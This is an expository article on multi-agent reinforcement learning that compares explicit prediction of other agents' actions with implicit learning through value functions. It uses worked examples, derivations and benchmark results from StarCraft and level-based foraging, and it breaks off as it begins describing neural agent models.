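# Modelling other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning: explicit action prediction versus implicit value learning

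## Learning alongside agents that are also learning

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or players in a game, in one environment. Each agent's reward depends partly on its peers (all the other agents, whether partners or opponents), so the agent needs some estimate of what they will do.

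Researchers have mainly used two approaches to make that estimate. In explicit modelling, the agent learns a separate function that predicts a peer's likely actions. In implicit modelling, it has no such predictor, and its peers' behaviour affects only the values or policy it learns. An intermediate approach predicts peers' actions but uses the predictions only to train the agent's neural network.

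### One agent and its values

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the standard setting for a single agent, the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

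Much of the field works through the action value Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy could simply take the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, estimates them from experience. After each step the agent makes one correction:

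Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. In a finite environment with fixed rules, the estimates converge to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α on a suitable schedule. To keep exploring, the agent usually takes a random action with some small probability and the highest-valued one otherwise.

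### Several agents and a matching game

Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extend this setting to multiple agents, each with its own actions and reward function. The rewards and the next state depend on the joint action, the combination of actions that all agents take at one step. The agents' rewards may be identical, exactly opposed, or anything in between.

A minimal example has one state and two agents. Each agent plays A or B, and both earn 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose one agent follows a fixed policy, playing A with probability 0.7.

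An explicit modeller counts. After 100 rounds with average luck it has seen 70 As and 30 Bs, so its agent model (the learned estimate of the peer's policy) puts 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. It also holds a value for each of the four joint actions: 10 for the two matches, 0 for the two mismatches. The expected action value is the value of one's own action averaged over the peer's possible actions, with the predicted probabilities as weights:

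- A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- B: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

An agent that combines joint-action values with agent models in this way is a joint-action learner.

An independent learner, the simplest kind of implicit modeller, keeps one value estimate for each of its own actions, A and B, and treats the peer as part of the environment. With one state and no future rewards to discount, the Q-learning update reduces to Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [ r − Q(A) ]. If α is 1/k on the k-th trial of A, Q(A) is the average of the rewards A has produced so far. A yields a reward of 10 in 70% of rounds and B in 30%, so the averages settle at 7 and 3.

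Both agents therefore learn the same values and the same best response, the policy that earns most against the peer's policy. Here the best response is to play A every time; copying the peer's 70/30 mixture would earn only 5.8 a round. The independent learner finds the best response without observing the peer's actions.

### When the peer learns too

The example is easy because the peer's policy is fixed. Suppose instead that after those 100 rounds the peer learns a policy that plays A only 20% of the time. The correct values are now 2 and 8, and B is the best response. The modeller's counts still include the first 100 rounds, so on average it takes 67 more before its estimate for A falls below one half and it switches. The independent learner's averages are also out of date. Its value for A falls as A earns less reward, but its value for B changes only when it tries B. Both agents can give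 old data less weight. Albrecht and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a modeller might count only the last ten actions it saw in a given state, and an independent learner can hold α constant. Both changes make the estimates noisier.

This is non-stationarity: the change in an agent's effective environment that its peers cause by changing their policies. It has an exact form. The chance that an independent learner *i* lands in state *s′* after its own action is an average over everything its peers might do:

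Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) ∝ Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Here *a₋ᵢ* stands for the actions of all the peers, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities that the peers' policies πⱼ give them. The rules of the game, *T*, stay fixed, but the peers' policies change, so the environment that agent *i* experiences changes too, and the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge are no longer enough. Herrmann and Abel call this a moving target in their university lecture slides, *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Because the peers are also adapting to agent *i*, the agents can cycle through policies without settling, as learners in rock-paper-scissors readily do. Existing convergence proofs cover restricted games, in some cases only those with two agents and two actions.

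A second difficulty is partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the state, such as the cells within a few steps of it, and perhaps not its peers' actions. One observation is then seldom enough to choose well, so the agent has to draw on its history of observations. Sometimes it can infer what it did not see. In the matching game, a reward of 10 after playing A means that the peer also played A, but rewards in larger games rarely give this much information.

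A third complication arises when neural networks replace the table of Q values because there are too many states to list. Such agents commonly train on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that discards its oldest entries as new ones arrive. Random batches break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, which otherwise makes training unstable, and the agent can use each experience many times. But the buffer also holds rounds that the peers played under policies they have since dropped. If half of each action's trials in the buffer came from before the peer's switch and half from after, the agent would learn values of 4.5 for A and 5.5 for B, when the true values are now 2 and 8.

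### Explicit and implicit modelling

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), gives the usual statement of the distinction. It defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the modelled agent, such as its next action, goal or class of behaviour. Explicit modelling builds that function, while implicit modelling encodes aspects of the other agents in some other structure or reasoning process. Its examples of implicit modelling include an agent that treats its peers as part of the environment's transition probabilities, as the independent learner does, and an agent that chooses among ready-made expert policies, each of which may be the right response to a particular opponent.

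Albrecht and Stone list two advantages of explicit models: different planning methods can use the same model, because it is separate from the planning, and a person can inspect it more easily. The matching game shows both. If the reward for matching on B rose to 30 while the peer kept to its 70/30 policy, a modeller that knew the new reward could immediately compute 0.3 × 30 = 9 for B against 7 for A and change its action, while the independent learner would have to discover the difference by playing B. An estimate that the peer plays A with probability 0.7 is also easy to interpret, whereas a value of 7 could mean that the peer plays A 70% of the time for a reward of 10 or all of the time for a reward of 7. For implicit modelling, they list one potential advantage: it merges modelling with planning, and so may more naturally exploit synergies between them. They add that an agent can combine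 the two approaches.

In practice, explicit and implicit modelling differ by degree, and four designs show the range. The independent learner, which learns only values, is at the implicit end.

An agent's network can also take in information about the peer, such as its last ten moves, and compress it into a few internal numbers before producing values for A and B. One of those numbers may come to track the peer's share of As quite closely, but only because that helps the network predict reward. Researchers disagree on whether this hidden representation counts as explicit or implicit modelling. Albrecht and Stone class a 2016 network by He and colleagues, which learns action values from features of the opponent, as implicit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) classes as explicit both networks that encode an opponent's behaviour into a hidden representation and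 networks that predict that behaviour.

The third design adds an output trained to predict the peer's next move. This auxiliary task shapes the network's internal features, and the agent does not have to use the prediction when it acts.

At the explicit end, a separate classifier's output enters the decision itself, as the 0.7 does in 0.7 × 10. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) describes a design close to this end, an agent for a two-player foraging game under fog. One network takes the opponent's visible movements as input and outputs a map of probabilities over the grid for where the opponent is heading. A second network, which learns the Q values, receives that map as an extra input. The map predicts a destination rather than an action, and the Q-network learns how much weight to give it. When the two networks started training together from scratch, the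 early maps were close to noise, so the Q-network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely recovered. An agent in that condition has an explicit model but behaves like an implicit learner. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the predictor beforehand, on games between scripted players. The opponent in the main training was also a fixed heuristic, not a learner.

### Level-based foraging

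Many experiments on these questions use level-based foraging, a grid game that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013, in which agents collect items. Each agent and item has a whole-number level. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, tries to collect an item, or does nothing. A group of agents collects an item if they all stand next to it, all try to collect it at the same step, and their levels add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 agent can collect a level-1 item alone but needs help with a level-2 item.

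In the standard version, the reward for an item is its level divided by the sum of all item levels on the grid, and the agents that collect it split this reward in proportion to their own levels. Albrecht and colleagues use a task with two level-1 agents, one level-1 item and one level-2 item. The small item gives 1/3 to the agent that collects it, and the large one gives 1/3 to each agent, so the agents compete for the first and have to cooperate on the second. As in the matching game, an agent that goes for the large item gains nothing unless its peer does too, but here the agents move around a grid for a dozen or so steps.

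The rules of the foraging game vary between experiments, which affects how much a prediction could help. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two agents and five items on a 9×9 grid that both agents see in full. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent sees only the 3×3 block around itself, and no agent can collect any item alone. Forced cooperation makes the game much harder to learn, because random exploration seldom brings the right agents to the right item at the same time. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), no algorithm learned the version in which three or more agents must all lift an item together. The 2026 communication study includes a task with six agents, but three are enough to collect any item. Petran and Edelkamp's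 foraging game has no levels. Players collect food by stepping on it, and the two players only compete.

### Three points of dispute

The matching game already raises three questions that divide the explicit, implicit and middle positions. The first is whether a prediction ever gives an agent information that its value function lacks, since the independent learner arrived at 7 and 3 without one. The second is which approach is more stable while everyone is learning, since both agents were slow to adjust when the peer changed its policy. The third is when prediction raises returns enough to justify the extra storage. The modeller kept four joint-action values and a set of counts, while the independent learner kept two numbers. This gap widens quickly with more agents and actions. For example, three foragers with six actions each have 216 joint actions in every state.

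## The case for leaving other agents inside the value function

A multi-agent environment rewards an agent for its actions, not for correctly predicting what its peers will do. If the agent can learn directly which actions earn high reward, an accurate simulation of its peers is only a means to that end and may be unnecessary. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) gives this as a reason for training a network on action values alone: "our goal is the best reward instead of accurately simulating opponents".

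### Fixed peers and the single-agent problem

In the matching game, the independent learner reached the same values as the modeller without observing the peer's moves. A short derivation shows that the same holds in any stochastic game where the peers' policies are fixed.

He and colleagues write *a* for the agent's own action and *o* for the combined action of all its peers. The peers choose *o* in state *s* with probability πᵒ(o | s). The joint action then leads to state *s′* with probability Tᴹ(s, a, o, s′) and brings the reward Rᴹ(s, a, o, s′). To find the value of *a*, average over what the peers might do and over where the game might go next:

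Q(s, a) = Σₒ πᵒ(o | s) Σₛ′ Tᴹ(s, a, o, s′) [ Rᴹ(s, a, o, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The future term, γ max Q(s′, a′), does not depend on *o*, so the sum over the peers' actions can come first. That gives the averaged transition function already described for an independent learner, and a similar average gives the reward function:

T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ πᵒ(o | s) Tᴹ(s, a, o, s′)

R(s, a, s′) = Σₒ πᵒ(o | s) Rᴹ(s, a, o, s′)

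(The reward formula is exact when the reward depends only on the state and the joint action. If it also depends on *s′*, each term needs a further weight for how likely *o* was to lead there, and the conclusion is the same.) What remains is

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the equation for the optimal action values in an ordinary single-agent Markov decision process, and the peers' actions no longer appear in it. As long as πᵒ stays fixed, T and R do too, so, as He and colleagues write, "standard Q-learning suffices".

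In level-based foraging, suppose two level-1 foragers stand next to the level-2 item, and one of them tries to collect it with probability 0.6 at each step. The other forager's attempts then succeed 60% of the time, for an expected immediate reward of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. From its point of view, this is the same as being alone with an item that it fails to collect 40% of the time. It doesn't have to compute these values, because its peer's choices supply random draws from T and R, and the Q-learning update averages them.

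The derivation requires the peers' policies to depend only on the state and to stay fixed. If a peer reacts to earlier moves, the state has to include those moves. Fixed policies are often unrealistic, according to He and colleagues, who warned that an agent that treats its peers as part of the world can be slow to respond when those peers adapt. For peers that are learning, the case for implicit modelling therefore rests on experiments.

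### Independent Q-learning

The simplest algorithm, independent Q-learning (IQL), which Ming Tan studied in 1993, ignores the second condition. Each agent applies the single-agent update to its own values, as the independent learner did in the matching game.

A recent neural version appears in *Quantum Frog* (2026), a cooperative game for two frogs. Each frog has its own Q-network, its own replay buffer and its own target network, a lagging copy that supplies the values of next states. Frog A minimises

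L_A = E[ ( r_A + γ max Q_A(s′) − Q_A(s, a_A) )² ]

and frog B does the same with its own reward. Both frogs observe the full state, including each other's position, and both learn at once. The designers expected instability, because this arrangement violates the convergence conditions of Q-learning.

IQL has another weakness. An independent learner cannot always tell randomness in the environment from a peer's exploration, as Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* If a forager's partner makes a random exploratory move away from the level-2 item, the forager lowers its value for the item as if the item itself were unreliable. Optimistic independent learners try to fix this by giving less weight to bad outcomes.

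### Independent PPO

Independent learning can also adjust the policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm from 2017, trains two networks. The actor turns the agent's observation *z* into action probabilities. The critic estimates V(z), the expected return from that observation onwards. In independent PPO (IPPO), both networks receive only the agent's own observations.

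Training alternates between play and updates. The agents play a stretch of the game, 64 or 128 steps in the experiments of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, under their current policies. For each step, the algorithm works out how much better things went than the critic had estimated:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(zₜ₊₁) − V(zₜ)

It then adds up these differences over the following steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ each time (0.99 × 0.95 in these experiments). The total, Aₜ, is the advantage of the action. The actor update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, but only up to a limit. If ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, the actor maximises the average of

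min( ρ Aₜ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 earns no further credit in that update once its probability passes 0.6. A similar clip restrains the critic. Peers affect these formulas only through the rewards and observations that follow from their actions.

### What the agent saves

An explicit modeller must see its peers' actions, at least during training, because those actions are its predictor's targets. In a partially observable game, the peers may be out of sight. An independent learner needs only its own observations, actions and rewards.

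Leaving other agents inside the value function also avoids learning values for joint actions. The largest teams in the StarCraft benchmark described below have 27 agents. With just six actions each, they would have about 10²¹ joint actions in every state. A neural network can approximate a joint-action value function without listing every entry, but it still has to learn that function from data.

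Finally, a modeller's prediction errors affect its decisions. In the matching game with a peer that plays A with probability 0.7, a modeller whose classifier gives A a probability of only 0.45 computes expected rewards of 4.5 for A and 5.5 for B. It therefore plays B and earns an average of 3 a round instead of 7, even if its joint-action values are perfect. An independent learner can also be wrong if its trials are too few or out of date, but each reward directly corrects the value estimates it uses to choose actions.

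### The StarCraft results

The main evidence for independent learning came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a 2019 benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius. Its allies learn at the same time, while the enemies follow the game's built-in AI, which does not learn.

Much of the field's effort had gone into methods that give agents extra information during training that they don't have when they act. QMIX learns a value function for each agent and combines them into a team value with a network that takes in the full state. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has the same kind of actors as independent PPO (IPPO), but its central critic takes in information about the whole environment.

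Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO on 16 of the maps at the hardest difficulty setting. After 10 million steps, its median win rate was 80% on corridor, where six units face 24, against 0% for MAPPO in another group's tests. IPPO won 60% against MAPPO's 9% on 6h_vs_8z (six units against eight), and 90% against 80% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z (eight against nine). IPPO also beat QMIX on all three maps, and it was generally better and more stable than IQL. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps in the ablation, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it.

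Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then ran all 23 maps with six random seeds and retuned the baselines. IPPO's median win rate was above 80% on every map but one. These are their figures for five of the harder maps, in per cent:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
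| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

MAPPO's score on corridor went from 0 to 100 between the two studies, so the 2020 finding that a central critic hurts did not hold up. The critic's input is one likely reason. Yu and colleagues found that the state description supplied with the benchmark omits details such as which actions an agent has available, and that adding them helped on the harder maps. The finding that IPPO comes close to MAPPO on nearly every map held up, but results varied a lot between runs, and IPPO's standard deviation on 6h_vs_8z was 33 points.

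Results were similar in Google Research Football, where a learning team tries to score against scripted opponents. Each player observes the complete state, so a central critic adds no information. In a three-against-one drill, PPO succeeded in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and have to interpret their partners' moves. With two players trained together, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9, but with five, IPPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. Neither algorithm has a component that models the partners' intentions, so MAPPO's result still supports implicit modelling, though not fully independent learning.

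These experiments have two limitations. First, none of the baselines in the table trains a predictor of peers' actions, so the comparisons do not test one. They show that extra information about peers during training often adds little, which makes it less likely that a predictor would add much. Second, the agents were less independent than the name suggests, because they all shared one set of network weights, so each agent's allies were running its own policy. When Yu and colleagues gave every MAPPO agent separate weights, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88% to 11% on 6h_vs_8z and from 91% to 13% on MMM2, another hard map. They did not report the same test for IPPO.

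### Do these tasks require coordination?

A sceptic can reply that independent learners do well on SMAC because its battles demand little coordination. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found support for this in *SMACv2*, where they trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number. On several maps, these policies matched ordinary MAPPO, because each battle began in nearly the same way and a memorised sequence of moves was enough to win.

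But these blind policies failed on corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m. Three of these are the maps where IPPO had beaten QMIX in 2020. The criticism is therefore serious for the easy maps but much weaker for the maps that established IPPO's reputation.

Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions, and the blind policy learned nothing useful on it. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so the central critic again added little. Independent learning no longer led, because QMIX was generally better than both, and clearly so on two maps. In a harder variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy could be sure of seeing it later, which forced agents to rely on what their allies knew. QMIX and MAPPO, the two methods tested on this variant, both struggled.

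Neither version of SMAC changes how the enemy fights. SMAC-HARD, a further successor, lets researchers vary the enemy's scripts. The experiments in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also vary the enemy units' tactics, while keeping the map fixed. The single-agent reduction covers opponents that follow one unchanging script, so testing against such a script makes an agent with no model of its opponents look more capable than it is.

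SMAC may also lack the problems that hurt independent learners most. One is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on a poor but safe joint action because the better one lowers their reward whenever only some of them attempt it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO was prone to this in a hunting game that penalised failed cooperation, but saw no sign of it in SMAC. They suggested that a battle breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a similar explanation for SMACv2, where methods with no explicit model of coordination also do well. The StarCraft results are good evidence about games in which agents can adjust to one another step by step, but provide little evidence about games that punish a failed attempt.

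In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 cooperative scenarios, with separate weights for every agent and all agents learning together. They compared policies that had memory with policies that reacted only to the current observation. Memory reliably raised returns in 16 scenarios, including all 12 StarCraft-style ones, which came from a faster reimplementation of the original StarCraft benchmark. It did not do so in any of the 16 layouts of Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen.

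Tessera and colleagues also found that in 30 of the 37 scenarios, one agent's past carried information about a teammate's next action beyond what the teammate's own past revealed. So agents without predictors do learn to respond to one another, although the count includes any scenario where either IPPO or MAPPO showed the effect. A low score in the audit can reflect a weak learner as well as an undemanding task. Memory made no significant difference in Hanabi, for example, which requires inference about hidden cards, and Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' failure to use their memory.

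Returns can also hide coordination failures. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured how agents cooperated as well as their returns, with all agents learning together. In two-agent foraging, IQL's return was 0.994 and MAPPO's was 0.984, but IQL had 65% fewer failed attempts to collect an item than MAPPO. In a warehouse task with four robots, IPPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. These results favour the independent learners more than returns alone would suggest.

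The comparison went the other way on a third task, where agents had to divide a list of jobs among themselves and a conflict occurred whenever two or more chose the same one. Even after Cardei and colleagues added a penalty for conflicts, IQL's conflict rate was 0.23, against 0.12 for QMIX and 0.08 for a method that trains all the agents centrally. The penalty changed task returns by less than 0.4% for every method. An agent with no estimate of its peers' choices may well conflict with them more often, and a benchmark that reports only return would not show this.

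### Recognising a peer from memory

An independent learner with no memory has to settle on one response to every peer it might meet. Memory lets it respond differently to different peers, and the single-agent reduction extends to this case. Suppose each episode draws a peer at random from a fixed population, and the peer's policy stays fixed during the episode. The peer's type is then a hidden part of the state, so the agent faces a single-agent problem under partial observability, and its best action depends on the history of the episode.

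If the matching game has two equally common types of peer, one that plays A 90% of the time and one that plays B 90% of the time, an agent without memory earns 5 a round on average from either action. If the peer's first move is A, the chance that it is an A-player rises to 0.9, and the chance that it plays A next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Playing A is then worth 8.2 and playing B 1.8. A recurrent network, which updates a set of internal numbers after every step, can learn from reward alone to copy the peer's first move, since copying it earns more reward than ignoring it. A transformer can learn the same thing by using the whole history as input. Neither network needs a label for the peer's type or an output that identifies it.

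An early version of the idea gave a Q-network an extra branch that took in a hand-designed record of the opponent's play, such as how often it had made each kind of move. He et al. tested this network in a simulated football game against a rule-based opponent that picked an attacking or a defending mode at random for each game. Against the attacking mode, a plain Q-network earned a reward of 0.81 and the network with the extra branch earned 0.88, close to the 0.90 of a network trained against that mode alone. Against the defending mode, all three earned about 0.5.

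Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, took this much further. Their agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. An agent met another learner in half of its episodes and a fixed player in the other half. Each fixed player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of player it faced.

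The experiments used two kinds of agent, both with a small recurrent network. The first used an independent actor-critic algorithm (A2C), which is similar to IPPO without the clipping, and treated its peers as part of the environment. The second predicted its own actions, observations and rewards, and used those predictions to plan. Because its observations included the peer's last move, it partly modelled the peer explicitly. Both kinds learned to cooperate with other learners.

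The agents ended in mutual defection instead of cooperating when Weis and colleagues left the fixed players out of training. The same happened when the agent was told at the start of each episode either a fixed peer's exact probabilities or that its peer was a learner. This information left the learners worse off with one another.

Weis and colleagues traced the reason in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to infer each player's strategy and reach the best response within an episode. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to exploit the frozen agent's adaptation by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters learned against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that already has its peer's description doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its partner has no adaptation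 to exploit.

This result concerns which outcome two learners reach, and it does not show that prediction is harmful in general. The agent that predicted its observations cooperated too. The setting also favours agents that rely on memory, because it has only two actions and two players, and the peer's last move is visible. The purely implicit agents were the less reliable of the two kinds. When A2C exploiters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

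## The case for predicting other agents' actions

In the matching game, the independent learner's value of 7 for A combines the peer's 70% probability of playing A with the reward of 10 for a match. The probability changes as the peer learns, but the reward stays fixed. Supporters of explicit modelling conclude that an agent should store the two separately, so that it can relearn the probability without relearning the reward.

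When the peer drops from playing A 70% of the time to 20%, the joint-action learner's four values (10, 0, 0, 10) are still correct. If its agent model counts only the last ten actions, the number of As in that window falls on average by half an action per round, from seven to below five after five rounds, and the learner switches to B. An independent learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 needs about 16 rounds before its value for A falls below its outdated value of 3 for B. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make its values noisier.

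The second argument is that a learner can assign credit more accurately if it accounts for other agents' actions. In rock-paper-scissors, rock earns +1 against scissors and −1 against paper. Albrecht's lecture slides, *Multi-Agent Learning II*, point out that an independent learner cannot tell these cases apart, so its value for rock rises and falls from round to round. A learner that stores a value for each joint action keeps the two results separate. If such a learner fails to collect the level-2 item in foraging because its partner wandered off, the failure lowers only the value of "I collect, my partner leaves", not the value of "we both collect".

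*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) analyses an extreme case for agents that adjust their policies directly. *N* agents each choose at random between two actions, and they earn a reward only if all of them choose the correct one. The chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction is 0.5 to the power *N*, or 1 in 1,024 for ten agents. Later StarCraft results for independent PPO suggest that many games are easier than this because they reward partial progress.

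A separate agent model has uses beyond choosing the next action. Albrecht and Stone give the example of a chess tutor that models a student's play to find the student's weaknesses. A planner can also use the model to get a peer's likely moves when it simulates possible futures.

### Counting actions

The oldest method is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951 for games with a single state. Each agent assumes that its peer draws actions from one fixed distribution, and estimates that distribution by counting. If C(aⱼ) is the number of times peer *j* has played action *aⱼ*, the agent model is

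π̂ⱼ(aⱼ) = C(aⱼ) / Σ C(a′ⱼ)

Before the first observation, the model gives every action the same probability. In each round the agent plays the action with the highest expected reward under the model.

Albrecht and colleagues trace the first ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two agents that both learn this way. Both open with rock. Each agent's model then predicts rock with certainty, so both switch to paper, which they play for three rounds. By the fifth round, each has seen one rock and three papers. The expected rewards are now −0.75 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.5 for scissors, so both switch to scissors. The agents keep changing actions in this way as their models update.

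Claus and Boutilier brought the idea into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1998. In a game with many states, a single distribution is too crude, because a forager behaves differently next to an item than in an empty corner. The modeller therefore keeps separate counts for each state:

π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | s) = C(s, aⱼ) / Σ C(s, a′ⱼ)

Choosing what to condition predictions on is harder if the other agent also reacts to the past. Predictions based on too little history are unreliable, but if the model uses too much, the agent seldom sees the same situation twice. A model conditioned on the last eight observations, each with six possible values, needs up to 1,679,616 action distributions. Albrecht and Stone's survey describes several ways to handle this. One method from 2005 keeps counts for many subsets of the recent history and uses whichever subset gives the most certain prediction. A poker program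 from 2004 groups similar betting sequences and gives recent observations more weight, so it can adapt to an opponent who changes style.

### From counts to a decision

The agent model says what peers will probably do, and the joint-action values say what each combination is worth. The expected action value combines them:

AVᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over every combination *a₋ᵢ* of the peers' actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities that the agent models give to the actions in that combination. The best response is the action with the highest AV. After each step, the agent sees the joint action *a*, its own reward and the next state. It adds one to the count for each peer's action and then corrects one joint-action value:

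Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ max AVᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

This is Q-learning with two changes. The table has an entry for each joint action, and the value of the next state comes from AV, because the agent can choose only its own part of the next joint action.

Suppose a forager steps next to the level-2 item, where its peer is already standing. In the new state, collecting has a value of 1/3 if the peer collects too and, say, 0.2 if it does not, since the forager can try again. If the agent model predicts a 0.6 chance that the peer collects, the expected value of collecting is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. With no reward for the step and γ = 0.99, the update target is 0.277, provided collecting is the best action in the new state.

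This calculation also limits the argument for separation. Joint-action values in a long game include predictions about what peers will do later, so they go out of date when peers change. If the peer's chance of collecting falls to 0.1, the correct target drops to 0.211 or lower, but the old 0.277 stays in the table until the forager takes that step again. Only the immediate rewards and the rules for moving between states are independent of the peers' policies. Relearning the predictions alone therefore works fully in the matching game but only partly in foraging.

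The product in the formula is a second approximation, because it treats the peers' choices as independent. Suppose two peers always go to the same item, choosing the left or the right one with equal probability. Separate models correctly predict that each goes left half of the time, but the product of their predictions gives a probability of 0.25 that both go left, when the true probability is 0.5. An agent that needs both of them there would undervalue going left. Albrecht and Stone note that researchers in robot soccer have modelled whole teams for this reason.

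Other joint-action learners have no agent models and instead assume that peers behave as game theory prescribes. Minimax Q-learning, which Littman introduced in 1994, assumes the worst possible opponent. Albrecht and colleagues compare it with independent Q-learning in his simplified soccer game. Against a hand-written opponent that did not learn, the minimax policy won 53.7% of episodes and the independent learner's policy won 76.3%, because the independent learner exploited the opponent's weaknesses. Against an opponent trained specifically to beat each finished policy, minimax won 37.5% and the independent learner won none. Learning agent models avoids the pessimistic assumption and requires only the agent's own rewards, whereas these game-theoretic methods require every agent's rewards. But a joint-action learner with agent models, like the independent learner, plays a single best action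 in each state, so a peer that studies it can exploit it in the same way.

### The tabular foraging test

Albrecht and colleagues compared the approaches in the two-agent foraging task described earlier, on an 11×11 grid. Every episode started from the same positions and lasted at most 50 steps. Both agents saw the whole state and each other's actions, and they learned at the same time with the same algorithm. All algorithms used a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate that fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 80,000 steps.

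On average over 50 runs, joint-action learners with agent models reached the optimal 13-step joint policy after about 500,000 training steps. Independent Q-learners needed about 600,000. Central Q-learning, in which one learner picks both agents' actions, took even longer.

The joint-action learner reached the same policy as the independent learner in less time, even though it had to learn 36 values in each state rather than 6. Albrecht and colleagues attribute its speed to the agent models, which they say reduced the variance of the update targets, and they cite the smaller spread between runs as evidence. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The gap was about a sixth of the training time on one small task with one learning rate, and a different rate might have changed it.

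Albrecht's lecture slides also report a wider test, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran in 2012. Agents using five different algorithms, two of which modelled their opponents, learned alongside one another. The games had a single state and two actions per agent, and included 78 two-agent games and 500 random three-agent games. No algorithm was clearly best across convergence, reward, fairness and several other measures.

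### Replacing the tables with networks

Counts are useless in a state the agent has never visited, and under partial observability the agent doesn't know the state at all. The deep version that Albrecht and colleagues describe replaces both tables with neural networks. Each agent model is a classifier that takes the agent's own observation history *hᵢ* and outputs a probability for each action of peer *j*. Its training loss is the cross-entropy between that output and the action the peer took:

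L = − log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | hᵢ)

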